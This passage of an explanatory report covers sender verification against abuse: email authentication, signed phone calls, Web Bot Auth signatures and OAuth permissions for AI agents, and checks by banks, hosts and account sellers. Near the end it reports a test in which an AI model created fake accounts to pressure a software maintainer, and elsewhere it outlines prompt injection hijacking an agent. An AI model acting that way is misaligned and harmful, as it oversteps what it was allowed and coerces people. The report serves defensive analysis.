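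Verification is still useful because it lets spam filters rely on the sender's domain name. If a filter favoured mail from shop.example without verifying it, it would also favour mail from anyone forging that domain. When mail is verified, the filter can count how often recipients mark the domain's messages as spam and use that record to decide how to treat the next one. Google's 0.3% limit on spam complaints depends on verification, since it would be unfair to hold a shop responsible for complaints about mail it never sent.

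The benefit of verifying senders depends on how many messages a filter accepts from a domain with no sending history. Suppose a domain costs $10 and each spam message earns a tenth of a cent. If the filter blocks the domain only after 50,000 messages, the domain adds just 0.02 cents to the cost of each message, and the spammer can buy another. If a new domain can send only 500 messages before it has built up a good history, the domain adds 2 cents per message and the spam loses money. An AI agent can register the domains, set up their DNS records and vary the wording with little human work, but it still has to pay the registration fees. Limits on new domains would make hijacked mailboxes with a good history more valuable, just as personhood credentials would make verified accounts more valuable.

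### How phone companies sign calls

STIR/SHAKEN is a set of standards for verifying the number that a caller displays. The caller's phone company creates a short record containing the number, the company's name and an attestation level, which indicates how much the company knows about the caller. The company signs the record and sends it with the message that sets up the call. The recipient's phone company then uses a public key to check the signature.

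A phone company needs a certificate to sign calls, and an industry body decides which companies may have one. The caller signs nothing, so the signature's reliability depends on whether the phone company is careful and honest. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, explains the three levels. The last column gives measurements from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which are based on calls received by hundreds of phone companies that buy its software.

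| Level | What the signing company claims | Share that were robocalls, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | It put the call on the network, knows its customer and has verified that the customer may use this number | 1.6% |
| B | It put the call on the network and knows its customer, but hasn't verified the right to the number | 3.8% |
| C | It can't vouch for the caller, for example because the call came from abroad | 7.8% |

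A call with C-level attestation was almost five times as likely to be a robocall as one with A-level attestation. But a phone company that blocked every C-level call would block about 12 other calls for each robocall, so the attestation level is useful only as one sign among several.

Many signatures never reach the recipient because they travel in a part of the setup message that exists only on internet-based networks. If a call crosses an older telephone circuit, the signature is lost, even if both ends of the call support STIR/SHAKEN. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) describes a remedy in which the first company sends the signed record separately over the internet, and a company further along the route retrieves it. Calls from abroad are a separate problem because the US company that receives them usually doesn't know the caller. *Robocalls* (2026) reports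 that robocallers have adapted to both weaknesses.

### Five years of signed calls in the United States

Congress ordered the adoption of STIR/SHAKEN in 2019, and the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor; Implementation of TRACED Act* (2020) required internet-based networks to adopt it by 30 June 2021. According to TransNexus figures that the FCC quotes, the share of calls that still had a signature on arrival fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025. By August 2026 it had risen to 54.8%, the highest TransNexus had seen.

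The average combines very different rates for large and small carriers. BriefGlance's *Robocall Mitigation Gap Widens Between US Telecom Giants and Smaller Carriers* reports that 85% of traffic between the largest carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones. The figures come from Transaction Network Services (TNS), which analyses calls for carriers. Smaller carriers rely more on old circuits. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025*, TransNexus suspects that some providers choose these circuits to strip out signatures and hide that they signed a bad call.

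Many illegal calls have signatures, though estimates of the share come from samples that can't be combined. The telecommunications company ZipDX told the FCC that the originating company had signed the call in about 65% of tracebacks (investigations that follow a suspicious call to its source). The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that falsely displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had A-level or B-level attestation. The caller-identity company Numeracle estimates that 48% of illegal calls have A-level attestation.

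An A-level attestation on a falsified number means that the signing company was careless, dishonest or deceived. In the first half of 2025, TNS found that smaller carriers had given A-level attestation to 57% of their calls from invalid numbers, compared with around 8% for certain large carriers. The FCC found that Lingo Telecom had given A-level attestation to 3,978 robocalls with falsified numbers and an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice. Lingo had relied on its customer's word that the customer could use the numbers. An A-level attestation can also be technically correct but useless. In SIM-box fraud, callers route their calls through racks of ordinary mobile SIM cards, so the calls look like normal mobile calls. TNS (2026) gives this fraud as a reason for the declining trust in attestations.

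Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, fell sharply after the 2021 deadline but have started to rise again. The figures below come from the FTC's *DNC Data Book 2025* and cover years ending in September.

| Fiscal year | All complaints about unwanted calls | Complaints about robocalls |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5,008,987 | 3,427,949 |
| 2022 | 3,054,237 | 1,844,210 |
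| 2023 | 2,118,808 | 1,157,748 |
| 2024 | 2,085,410 | 1,099,229 |
| 2025 | 2,618,077 | 1,601,611 |

Robocall complaints fell by 68% over three years, then rose by 46% in a single year. STIR/SHAKEN may deserve some credit for the fall, but the number of calls did not follow the same pattern. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) reports a record 5.5 billion robocalls in October 2022, well after the STIR/SHAKEN deadline and while complaints were falling. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) estimates that there were still just over 4.25 billion in June 2026. These totals include legal calls, such as appointment reminders, so illegal calls may have fallen more than the total did. Complaints may also have fallen because people stopped answering unknown numbers or stopped bothering to complain.

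### The power to refuse

Email sender verification spread quickly once a few large email providers required it. Google and Yahoo can refuse unverified mail on their own, and doing so mostly hurts the sender. A shop that can't reach Gmail users has a strong reason to fix its records within days.

Phone companies have less freedom, since the FCC decides when they may or must block a call and protects emergency calls from blocking. In August 2026, 45% of calls arrived unsigned. Refusing them all would have cut off a large number of honest callers, many of whose signatures had been lost on the way. Companies also earn money from the illegal calls they carry. ZipDX found that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analysed, yet other companies continued to accept traffic from known offenders.

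In May 2026, the FCC proposed to close several of these gaps. Companies would have to investigate the carriers that send them calls, stop choosing old circuits when a better route exists, and block most unsigned calls that reach them directly over internet-based links. In the proposal, the FCC also asks whether this might drive dishonest companies to use only old circuits. On 19 November 2026, it voted to bar three Chinese carriers from direct access to US phone numbers (Mack, 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*).

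Both networks took many years to adopt verification. SPF took more than ten years to reach just under half of the most popular domains, whereas the bulk-sender rules changed millions of domains within months. Call signing had a legal deadline almost from the start, but five years after that deadline, little more than half of calls arrived with a signature. A deadline seems to work much better when someone at the receiving end can enforce it on each message.

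Small email senders also generally had less to do than small phone companies. An email sender needs a few DNS records and must know how to set them up, and its mailing company often does much of the work. The email company Mailgun notes that many low-volume senders had little to change, although 36.9% of the people in its survey didn't know the new rules. A small phone company may need new equipment and new connections to other carriers. The FCC judged in 2020 that the costs were high compared with small companies' revenues and gave those with up to 100,000 lines until June 2023. It later moved the deadline a year earlier for small companies without their own networks, because they were a likely source of illegal robocalls.

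Such exemptions are fair to small operators, but attackers can seek out the exempt ones. Email's threshold has the same weakness, since a spammer could stay under it by sending 4,900 messages a day from each of 100 domains. Yahoo doesn't give an exact number, and Google's older requirement for some authentication also covers small senders. A basic rule for everyone, with stricter rules for large senders, therefore seems better than exempting small senders completely.

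### Other kinds of sender

Experience with phone calls suggests that anyone who vouches for a sender should face a penalty for being wrong. Otherwise, a company that callers pay has an incentive to give them the highest rating. Signatures also have to pass intact through every intermediary, or recipients will have to accept unsigned messages. These lessons apply to AI agents that sign their web requests under Web Bot Auth, as does the lesson from spam that a new identity should start with little trust.

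Websites would find it hard to copy email providers' practice of refusing unauthenticated senders. Every honest email sender can authenticate its mail, whether a person or a program wrote it, so Gmail can require authentication. People's web browsers don't sign their requests, and an agent can use an ordinary browser. A website that refused all unsigned requests would turn away nearly all its human visitors, so it can at most give signed agents better treatment, such as higher rate limits.

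Reputation works best against senders who contact many people. A spammer needs to reach thousands, and complaints from the first few hundred can protect the rest. An agent that breaks into one company may send only a few hundred requests under a name with a clean record, and the first complaint may come after it has copied the files.

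## Signed identities and limited authority for AI agents

To give some agents better treatment, website operators need to know where those agents come from. For years they have relied on a request's internet address and its "user agent", a line of text that names the program sending it. Both are weak evidence, because any program can copy that text and cloud companies rent the same addresses to one customer after another. Web Bot Auth instead adds a digital signature to each request.

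*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current rules. Thibault Meunier works at Cloudflare and Sandor Major at Google. An IETF working group adopted the document on 1 September 2026, but as of December it is still a draft. This version expires on 5 March 2027.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an AI company runs a shopping assistant from the domain agent.example, and a customer asks the assistant to find a gift card at shop.example. The company has already created a private key and published the matching public key in a directory, a short file at a fixed location on agent.example. When the assistant requests the shop's gift-card page, the company's software adds three headers, which are lines of information sent with the request.

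| Header | Contents in this example |
|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | agent.example, where the shop can find the public key |
| Signature-Input | A list of what the signature covers, the time of signing, the expiry time, a fingerprint of the key and the label "web-bot-auth" |
| Signature | The signature itself |

The signature has to cover the shop's domain, the Signature-Agent entry and the details in Signature-Input. If *m* stands for all of this text, the software calculates

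*s* = Sign(private key, *m*)

The company can also include the exact page or the type of request in *m*, but the draft doesn't require it.

The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, then checks the request.

1. It reads the headers and rejects the signature if it has expired.
2. It looks for a stored copy of the directory on agent.example. If it has none, it fetches one over an encrypted connection, which confirms that the file comes from that domain.
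3. It picks the public key that matches the fingerprint.
4. It rebuilds *m* from the request it received and uses the public key to check *s*.

If the check succeeds, someone with the company's private key signed the request, as long as nobody has broken the underlying cryptography. The shop keeps the public key for later visits. If the shop can't reach the directory, Meunier and Major advise treating the request as "unverified" rather than forged, because agent.example may be offline.

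The shop must store each key with the address it came from. If it stored only the keys and had once fetched one from crook.example, a fraudster could sign a request with that key and write agent.example in the header. The shop would find the key, accept the signature and credit the request to agent.example, whose owner would have no way to notice. DMARC prevents a similar trick in email by comparing the verified domain with the visible one.

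### Copied signatures and stolen keys

A signature that covers the shop's domain but not the page works for any request to that shop until it expires. Encryption hides it from most eavesdroppers, but a leaked server log or a dishonest intermediary could reveal it. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. In that time, an attacker sending ten requests a second with a copied signature could make 864,000 requests in the AI company's name. A one-minute expiry would reduce that to 600. According to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, Cloudflare suggests roughly a minute because it doesn't check whether someone has used a signature before.

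A website can detect copied signatures by requiring a nonce, a random number that the signer uses only once, then storing each nonce and rejecting repeats. This is hard for a large website because all its servers have to share one up-to-date record. The signature also doesn't cover the contents of a form unless the agent adds a hash of them, so an attacker could attach a copied signature to a different order.

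A stolen private key is worse, since the thief can keep making new signatures. The protocol has no way to revoke a key, so the company can only delete it from the directory. Each website keeps accepting the key until its stored copy of the directory expires. In the draft's sample directory, copies last a day.

### Which agent, and for whom

A valid signature shows only that the sender controls a key published at agent.example. The shop has to find out elsewhere which company that is. It also learns nothing from the signature about the customer or whether the request is honest. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) raises the same objection to the identity systems now being built for agents, which show who is asking but not whether to let them in. Cloudflare evidently doesn't consider verification enough either. Its *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) introduces a system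 for continually checking whether bots it has verified respect website owners' wishes, for instance by slowing down when a server reports too many requests.

Chan and colleagues describe a more detailed kind of identification, an **agent ID**, which would identify an agent instance rather than just the AI model. An instance is one running copy with its own user, memory and tools. Two instances of the same assistant may be working for an honest shopper and a thief, and a website would want to treat them differently. If the thief's agent created several sub-agents to split up the job, their IDs could link them to the original, so the website could stop that group without blocking the assistant's other users.

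**Identity binding** connects an instance, or its actions, to a legal identity. Someone has to verify the identity before attaching it to the agent. For example, an internet phone call made by an agent could carry a tag identifying the person who controls the agent, which would make phone fraud easier to trace. More than one person may be responsible, as when an employee runs an agent and a manager reviews its work. Chan and colleagues don't want identity binding everywhere, because leaks could expose users to harassment and the fear of exposure could silence whistleblowers.

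**Certification** would attach claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use, how much it may do without approval and whether it deletes sensitive data after use. These claims are reliable only if someone checks them. Chan and colleagues cite the company TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. A 2009 study found that the certified websites were significantly less trustworthy than others. An easily obtained seal appeals most to those who couldn't earn trust any other way, much as careless phone companies attract robocallers. Claims about an agent's tools also seem easier to verify than claims about its behavior, since researchers still can't guarantee how an agent will behave.

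Websites could also give agents a **separate channel**, such as an interface made for software. If malicious text began to spread from agent to agent, a website could close this channel and leave its ordinary pages open to people. It could attract agents to the channel with higher rate limits. Chan and colleagues warned in 2025 that the time to set up such channels might be short, because agents that could handle ordinary pages would need them less. Agents now browse and shop on ordinary pages, so a channel has to offer them something better.

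Web Bot Auth provides only a small part of this because it usually identifies only the platform. Meunier and Major leave user authentication out of the protocol and advise against tying a key to one person, to protect privacy.

### Permission instead of a password

A customer who wants an assistant to reorder groceries could give it their password. The assistant could then do anything the customer can, including changing the delivery address and the password. OAuth, a standard that many websites use for their "Log in with" buttons, lets the customer grant narrower access.

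1. The assistant's company sends the customer to the shop's own login page with a list of the permissions it wants, such as viewing past orders and placing new ones.
2. The customer logs in there and approves the list. The assistant never sees the password.
3. The shop gives the company a one-time code, which the company exchanges for an access token. This is a string of data that represents the permission and expires after, for example, an hour.
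4. The assistant includes the token in each request, and the shop refuses anything that the permission doesn't cover.

The customer can cancel the permission later without changing the password.

Narrow permissions are most useful when someone hijacks the agent. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Suppose the customer has $2,000 in gift-card balances. A hijacked assistant with the password could spend it all, while one with permission for a single grocery order of up to $80 could spend at most $80. But the shop has to offer a permission that narrow. If it offers only a general permission to place orders, the token still protects the password but protects little of the money.

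*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers of public services and businesses, recommends that before any consequential action, a service verify the operator's signature, confirm that the user's permission covers this exact action and hasn't lapsed, and then apply its own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh request for confirmation. Loosemore expects these limits to matter most when an agent works inside the customer's own browser or phone, because the agent may then look like an ordinary logged-in customer, with no signature or separate permission to check.

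Tokens also have weaknesses. Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it until it expires, as with a stolen session cookie. A fraudster can also persuade a victim to approve a malicious agent. Even a passkey doesn't prevent this, because the victim logs in on the real website before clicking "Allow". Chan and colleagues note that each token belongs to one service, so it can't be used to connect what an agent does at a shop with what it does at a bank, or to link sub-agents to the agent that created them.

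If the two systems were combined, a shop could see both which platform sent a request and what the customer allowed, but Web Bot Auth doesn't yet define how to combine them. Meunier and Major describe an agent that opens a page through another company's remote browser, where the agent and the browser each add a signature. The website can confirm that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it. They leave such delegation to a separate document.

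### One account behind a shared agent

Blocking a shared assistant, like blocking a shared address, shuts out honest users along with the abusive one. Cloudflare's position paper *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)*, published on 5 November 2026, addresses this problem. As Rijo (2026) summarises the argument in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, agents come between websites and their users, and the websites bear the losses from disputed purchases and abused passwords. Cloudflare proposes that a user should have the same relationship with a website, and everyone the same security duties, whether or not an agent is in between.

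One tool for this is the Hashed User ID, which Cloudflare generates by hashing the username separately for each domain. In simplified form,

*U* = hash(username, domain)

If one account makes 40 suspicious purchases through an assistant, the shop can block that account's *U* and keep serving the assistant's other customers. *U* differs from site to site, like the pseudonyms in personhood credentials, but two shops could still match customers by comparing the usernames they already have.

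The identifier works well against repeated abuse from one account, but much less well against credential stuffing. An attacker who tries 10,000 stolen passwords uses 10,000 usernames, so each identifier appears only once. If the attacker gets into an account, blocking its identifier also locks out the real owner. Visitors who never log in have no username to hash, which is one reason Cloudflare is also working on anonymous credentials. Only large customers who pay for Cloudflare's bot management can get early access to its *Account Abuse Protection*.

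Cloudflare wants open standards that let an agent prove who runs it and whom it works for. It has announced a coalition called Trusted Agent Delegation to take this work to the IETF, although Rijo notes that the company hasn't named the members. The paper deals mainly with agents on remote servers and separately covers agents that run on the user's own computer.

### Who signs and who checks

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025 and began accepting signatures in its verified bots programme that July. In August, Lee's *The age of agents* announced a separate category for "signed agents", which take instructions from many individual users. The first members were OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, the open-source agent Goose, and the remote browser providers Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

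Other large companies have followed, though often only partly. According to Rijo's explainer, Amazon signs browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents, with one key for the whole service and plans separate keys for customers. Google signs only some of its agent's requests and calls this experimental. It advises websites to keep checking internet addresses by default and to use signatures as a supplement. Visa and Mastercard built their agent payment systems on the same foundation in October 2025, and Shopify and the hosting company Vercel have added support for the protocol.

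Around 12 October 2026, Meta began signing a small share of the requests from its personal agent, Muse, and from one of its web crawlers. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that DataDome noticed the change, which Meta had not announced.

Partial signing gives websites little protection against impostors. If most real requests from Muse are unsigned, a shop can't reject an unsigned visitor that calls itself Muse without turning away real customers. A signature can confirm that a visitor is genuine, but websites can't treat a missing signature as evidence of a fake until Meta signs every request and tells them so. Email went through the same stage when domains published DMARC policies of "none".

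### Malicious agents without signatures

A thief can leave out the three headers and run the agent in an ordinary browser, or sign everything correctly from a newly registered domain, as spammers do. Meunier and Major acknowledge that nothing stops an agent from abandoning one address and setting up another. They designed the protocol for honest operators who want websites to recognise them. They add that a website can't infer anything about a sender from a missing signature, since the sender may be a person, a bot or someone with something to hide.

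Most requests on today's web are unsigned, so a missing signature reveals little, but it would become more informative if most honest agents signed. Suppose a shop's bot detector recognises 10,000 automated visits a day, 8,000 from customers' assistants and 2,000 from attackers. If nobody signs, one in five unsigned visits is malicious, and blocking them all would cost the shop a lot of sales. If 6,000 of the assistants' visits carry a signature from a platform the shop trusts, the shop can let those through and examine the other 4,000, half of which are malicious. If all the assistants sign, every unsigned visit the detector recognises as automated comes from an attacker. Signing doesn't help the shop catch an agent that the detector mistakes for a person.

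Signing also helps against attackers who use a well-known platform for convenience. The platform's systems can add the signature, so a user can't tell the agent to leave it out. A shop can report the abuse to the platform, which can look up the account and close it. This also works when an agent causes harm that nobody asked for, unless the agent reaches the internet without going through those systems. It doesn't work against a criminal who runs a downloaded model, because no platform is there to sign the agent's requests or close an account.

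### Websites that block agents

In October 2026, personal agents often couldn't access the websites where their users wanted to shop. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, says that Amazon deliberately blocked Muse from its shop, while Walmart unintentionally stopped agents by asking visitors to prove they were human. Bot checks and terms of service that forbid automated access also hindered tasks such as booking flights. Manic (2026), in *Businesses Treat Your AI Agent 3 Different Ways*, found that three businesses each responded differently to agents that month.

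Security systems can accidentally block an honest agent's purchase even when the user and the website both want it to go through. According to slides on reCAPTCHA and agents for a 2025 IETF meeting, anti-abuse systems put a lot of effort into spotting automation because so much of it is abusive, which makes honest agents "guilty by association". Signatures could fix much of this problem. Companies including Walmart, Meta and the payment company Stripe have begun work on an open standard for dealings between agents and businesses.

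Sites can also block agents deliberately for commercial reasons. An agent that buys exactly what its user asked for doesn't look at ads or pick up extra items. Cloudflare now lets its customers block chosen agents on just the pages that carry ads, an option that is hard to explain as a security measure. Amazon's block of Muse could plausibly have either motive, since a big shop has to worry about both fraudulent orders and lost advertising.

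A shop that blocks agents for security reasons should be more willing to admit one that signs its requests, carries a narrow permission and has an operator who will answer for fraud. These measures give a shop no reason to admit agents if it blocks them to protect its advertising, and the signature makes them easier to block. Even an honest operator therefore has a motive not to sign, because users will prefer an unsigned agent that completes the purchase to a signed one that gets turned away.

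### Open access

As more of the honest agents use signed identities, websites have more reason to block agents without them, which could make the web less open to software from outside a few large companies. In Doctorow's article, the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that Google's phone check shuts out people who choose unusual software. Requiring signed identities could also shut out a student who built a research tool, a small web archive or someone who runs a downloaded model at home.

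Agent Community, a blog about AI agents, criticises Cloudflare's list of recognised bots and agents as gatekeeping, though it accepts that the list is useful quality control for Cloudflare's customers. To be listed, operators have to apply, follow Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes them if their traffic goes quiet. The traffic requirement is especially hard for new agents to meet, because they may struggle to attract users while websites block them.

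Cloudflare's default settings also affect many websites at once. Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* reports that Cloudflare plans to automatically block any crawler used both for search indexing and for AI training or agents. Website owners may well welcome this, but Cloudflare has its own interest in identifying bots. On the day it began accepting signatures for verified bots, it also began a trial of a service that charges AI crawlers for access. Rijo's explainer points out that Cloudflare can't charge a crawler without knowing who operates it.

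The defence of the protocol is that it needs no gatekeeper, because anyone with a domain can publish a key and start signing without Cloudflare's approval or any earlier contact with the website. Meunier and Major write that the protocol gives websites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently, and advise websites to run their existing checks on requests they can't verify. Other organisations could publish competing lists of trustworthy agents, since a list only has to contain the addresses of the key directories.

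This answers the objection to the protocol better than it answers the objection to how websites will use it. Anyone can sign an email too, but Gmail's rules largely determine whether it arrives. If most websites rely on one company's list of approved agents, being able to sign does little for an agent that isn't on it.

Cloudflare also replies that once most traffic comes from agents, websites can't keep blocking everything that comes between them and their users, and will need some way to decide which agents to trust. The argument is reasonable, though Rijo notes that Cloudflare gives neither a figure for current agent traffic nor a date when agents might outnumber people.

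Signing reduces some people's privacy more than others', however. Millions of people can share the signature of a large AI platform, so it reveals little about any of them. Someone who runs an agent from their own domain has a signature that nobody else uses, and every website they visit could recognise it. They can avoid this by not signing, but then they look more like the attackers. Meunier and Major leave anonymous authentication out of the protocol, so it gives people who run their own agents no alternative.

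Websites could reduce the conflict by asking for signatures only where an agent can do real damage. Loosemore would turn away unsigned agents that try to do something consequential, such as making a payment. A shop could apply that rule at checkout and still let any program read its product pages, within ordinary rate limits.

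## Checks by suppliers of accounts, hosting, payments and AI models

When a shop refuses an unsigned agent at checkout, the agent's operator can register a new domain and come back with a valid signature. New names and addresses cost very little, but the operator has to buy the domain from a registrar, rent a server from a hosting company and collect the money through a bank or payment company. Each of these companies can refuse the operator or close the account later. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues) describes how online criminals build new schemes from parts sold by specialists, and many of those specialists depend on ordinary businesses too.

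An identity check, often called know-your-customer, establishes who a customer is before a supplier sells them hosting, phone numbers, payment services or access to an AI model. It hinders attackers most when there are few other suppliers and switching takes a long time. Spam research from around 2010 found that suppliers differed greatly in both respects.

### Following spam to the bank

Most spammers who advertised pills, fake watches and pirated software in 2010 were promoting shops owned by affiliate programs. These programs handled payment and shipping and typically paid the spammer 30% to 50% of each sale. *Click Trajectories*, a 2011 paper by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, traced this business from the email to the bank to find the part that would be hardest to replace.

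The researchers collected nearly a billion web links from spam between August and October 2010. Their software visited the advertised sites, grouped similar pages and matched them to 45 affiliate programs. They then attempted 120 purchases, each with a new prepaid Visa card. The payment was authorised in 76 cases, and the card issuer gave them records identifying the seller's bank.

Only 13 banks appeared in those records, and three of them handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. The researchers didn't buy from every site, so they calculated this share by assuming that all sites in a program used the same bank. Their purchases supported this assumption, with two exceptions.

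| What the seller needs | Alternatives around 2010 | Cost of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | About 900 accredited registrars | Under $1 when bought in bulk |
| Web hosting | Thousands of companies and millions of hijacked computers | From about $30 a month for hosting that ignores complaints |
| Bank account for card payments | A small number of willing banks | Setup fees and days or weeks of checks |

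Almost 40% of the advertised domains also came from a single registrar, but a seller could easily move to another. Levchenko and colleagues found no payment company that would open an account in less than five days. When they kept buying for another four months, only one new bank appeared. They suggested that banks issuing cards to Americans refuse certain payments to banks on a blacklist. Investigators could update the blacklist faster than sellers could open new accounts. An AI agent could set up domains and shops much faster than those spammers, but it couldn't shorten a bank's checks.

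### When card networks cut sellers off

By late 2011, brand owners and card networks were trying something similar. A brand owner made a test purchase from a site selling fakes and complained to the card network, which identified the seller's bank and told it to act or face fines. Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days, and a seller who lost its account could forfeit that money, sometimes more than $1 million.

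McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 affiliate programs over two years. They attempted 676 purchases, of which 429 succeeded, and obtained records of about 170 complaints. In nearly every case, the account named in a complaint disappeared within 30 days. The table shows the result of the researchers' next attempt to buy from a program after one of its accounts had gone out of use.

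| Type of seller | Accounts that went out of use | Next sale through the same bank | Next sale through another bank | No further successful purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, no complaint | 141 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Medicines, after a complaint | 32 | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Software, no complaint | 44 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software, after a complaint | 16 | 13% | 50% | 38% |

Complaints pushed sellers out of their banks, but they didn't make pharmacies any more likely to stop selling. Software sellers did stop more often, although 16 accounts is a small sample. McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to the persistence of one large software maker, which targeted every program and then each new account, so a bank that accepted such a seller could expect trouble almost immediately. Complaints against pharmacies were less consistent. Posts on criminal forums support this description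 of the software trade, including one announcing that all the software programs had closed. Two programs in fact survived by removing the complaining company's products, which left it with no grounds for another complaint.

Other sellers hid what they sold. At the start of the study, about 10% of pharmacy transactions carried the wrong business category, such as groceries or cosmetics. By the last two months, the share was closer to 70%. One software seller took payments through a Spanish car rental agency's account. A bank that discovered such an arrangement could close the account without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

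Pharmacies also tried to keep investigators out by checking their own customers. Some telephoned first-time buyers, and others asked for a driving licence or a prescription. After one program began demanding photo ID, a spammer who worked for it complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. Every check that legitimate suppliers add also makes some honest customers give up.

The campaign worked as well as it did because shoppers wanted to pay by card, and software sellers who switched to PayPal or Bitcoin had little success. An extortionist has more leverage over a victim than a seller has over a shopper and can insist on cryptocurrency, so pressure on card payments does little against ransom demands.

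### McColo and the return of spam

Hosting was much easier to replace. McColo, a hosting company in California, rented servers to criminals who ran some of the largest botnets. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) reports that complaints to the company had achieved nothing. The Washington Post then showed its findings to the two networks that connected McColo to the internet, and both cut it off on 11 November 2008. Six major botnets lost contact with their controllers.

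Spam fell immediately, by 70% according to Google's *2008* (2009), a review of the year's spam. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spammers, saw about 60% fewer delivery attempts. Clayton confirmed the fall at a British provider with about 150,000 customers, but found that some kinds of spam fell much more than others. Messages to addresses that didn't exist dropped from as many as 900,000 a day to about 50,000, and spam caught by blocklists of known spamming computers also fell disproportionately. Simple filters had already been stopping much of the spam that disappeared, so many users probably noticed a smaller improvement than these figures suggest.

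The computers stayed infected after the shutdown, so when McColo briefly got a new connection, they started sending spam again within hours. After McColo went offline for good, spam volumes began to rise within two weeks and took four months to return to their old level (Martin, 2009, *Spam levels recover*). If the recovery was steady, the shutdown prevented very roughly six weeks' worth of spam.

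Later shutdowns achieved less. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reports that spam recovered in under a month after the hosting company 3FN went down, and in two days after Real Host did. Spammers had probably learned not to keep all their controllers in one place. Martin reports that Google's researchers saw signs of this in early 2009, including sturdier botnets that each sent less spam. A hosting company can therefore interrupt an attack by refusing service, but the effect is unlikely to last unless other hosting companies refuse too.

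### The price of a fake account

Criminals also buy accounts on email services and social networks, and the prices give a rough measure of how well sign-up checks work. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission, at a median price of four cents each. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost 4.7 cents on average, compared with 3 cents for those without one.

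Phone checks made a much larger difference. The same sellers advertised Facebook accounts for 10 cents without phone verification and for 45 cents to $1.50 with it. The researchers couldn't test whether the Facebook accounts were real. Both kinds of account were on sale at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show how the price changed when Facebook introduced phone checks.

The researchers also helped Twitter disable 95% of the several million accounts they traced to these sellers. Of the accounts they bought immediately afterwards, 90% were suspended by the time they arrived. Prices didn't rise appreciably, so anyone tracking only prices would have missed a large, though perhaps temporary, fall in quality.

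A study of Google accounts the following year shows what happened as phone checks weakened and recovered. Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, in *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, found that sellers were exploiting free internet phone numbers:

1. They solved a CAPTCHA to get a number from a free texting service.
2. They used that number to claim five forwarding numbers from Google Voice.
3. They registered five Google accounts with each forwarding number.

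Solving one CAPTCHA therefore yielded 25 verified accounts. Human solvers charged 70 cents per thousand CAPTCHAs, or about 0.003 cents per account, while renting someone's phone number to receive one code cost about 20 cents. The trick accounted for 60% to 80% of the verified accounts that Google disabled between October and January, and the market price of such accounts fell by 30% to 40%.

In January, Google blocked the internet phone numbers that people could get by solving a CAPTCHA. It limited other known internet phone numbers, and numbers from some Indian and Indonesian phone companies, to one account each. The price of Google accounts then returned to its earlier level. Google (2015) later wrote that it had made its accounts 30–40% more expensive on the black market. If this refers to the same episode, the increase only reversed an earlier fall. By April, sellers had begun to find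 other internet phone services.

These studies suggest that a phone check is only as strong as the phone company behind the number. Current prices point the same way. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports average prices for a fake phone verification over the year to July 2025:

| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification |
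|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. At these prices, 10,000 verifications would cost $49,300 with Japanese numbers and $1,000 with British ones. But strict rules in one country don't protect its residents from accounts registered elsewhere. A Facebook account verified with a Russian number can post about American politics without most readers noticing where it was registered. WhatsApp and Telegram do show the phone number, so an attacker often needs a local one. Verifications for those two services cost about a dollar on average.

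Phone numbers also vary in quality. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, numbers from one large seller worked 21% of the time and numbers from another more than 90%. Much of the gap arose because some numbers were virtual, which platforms can often recognise, while others came from physical SIM cards. In April 2025 the UK passed a law against SIM farms, which are banks of SIM cards used to verify accounts in bulk. Russia has banned registering accounts for third parties. Sellers had stopped offering Russian numbers by September 2025, though those based in Russia still offered numbers from other countries.

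AI agents can open accounts without being asked. In a July 2026 test by AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. A phone check could make this harder for an agent that couldn't receive a code, but an agent with money could buy a verification as easily as a person can. A phone number also limits how many accounts one person can open less effectively than a personhood credential does.

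### Checks on cloud customers

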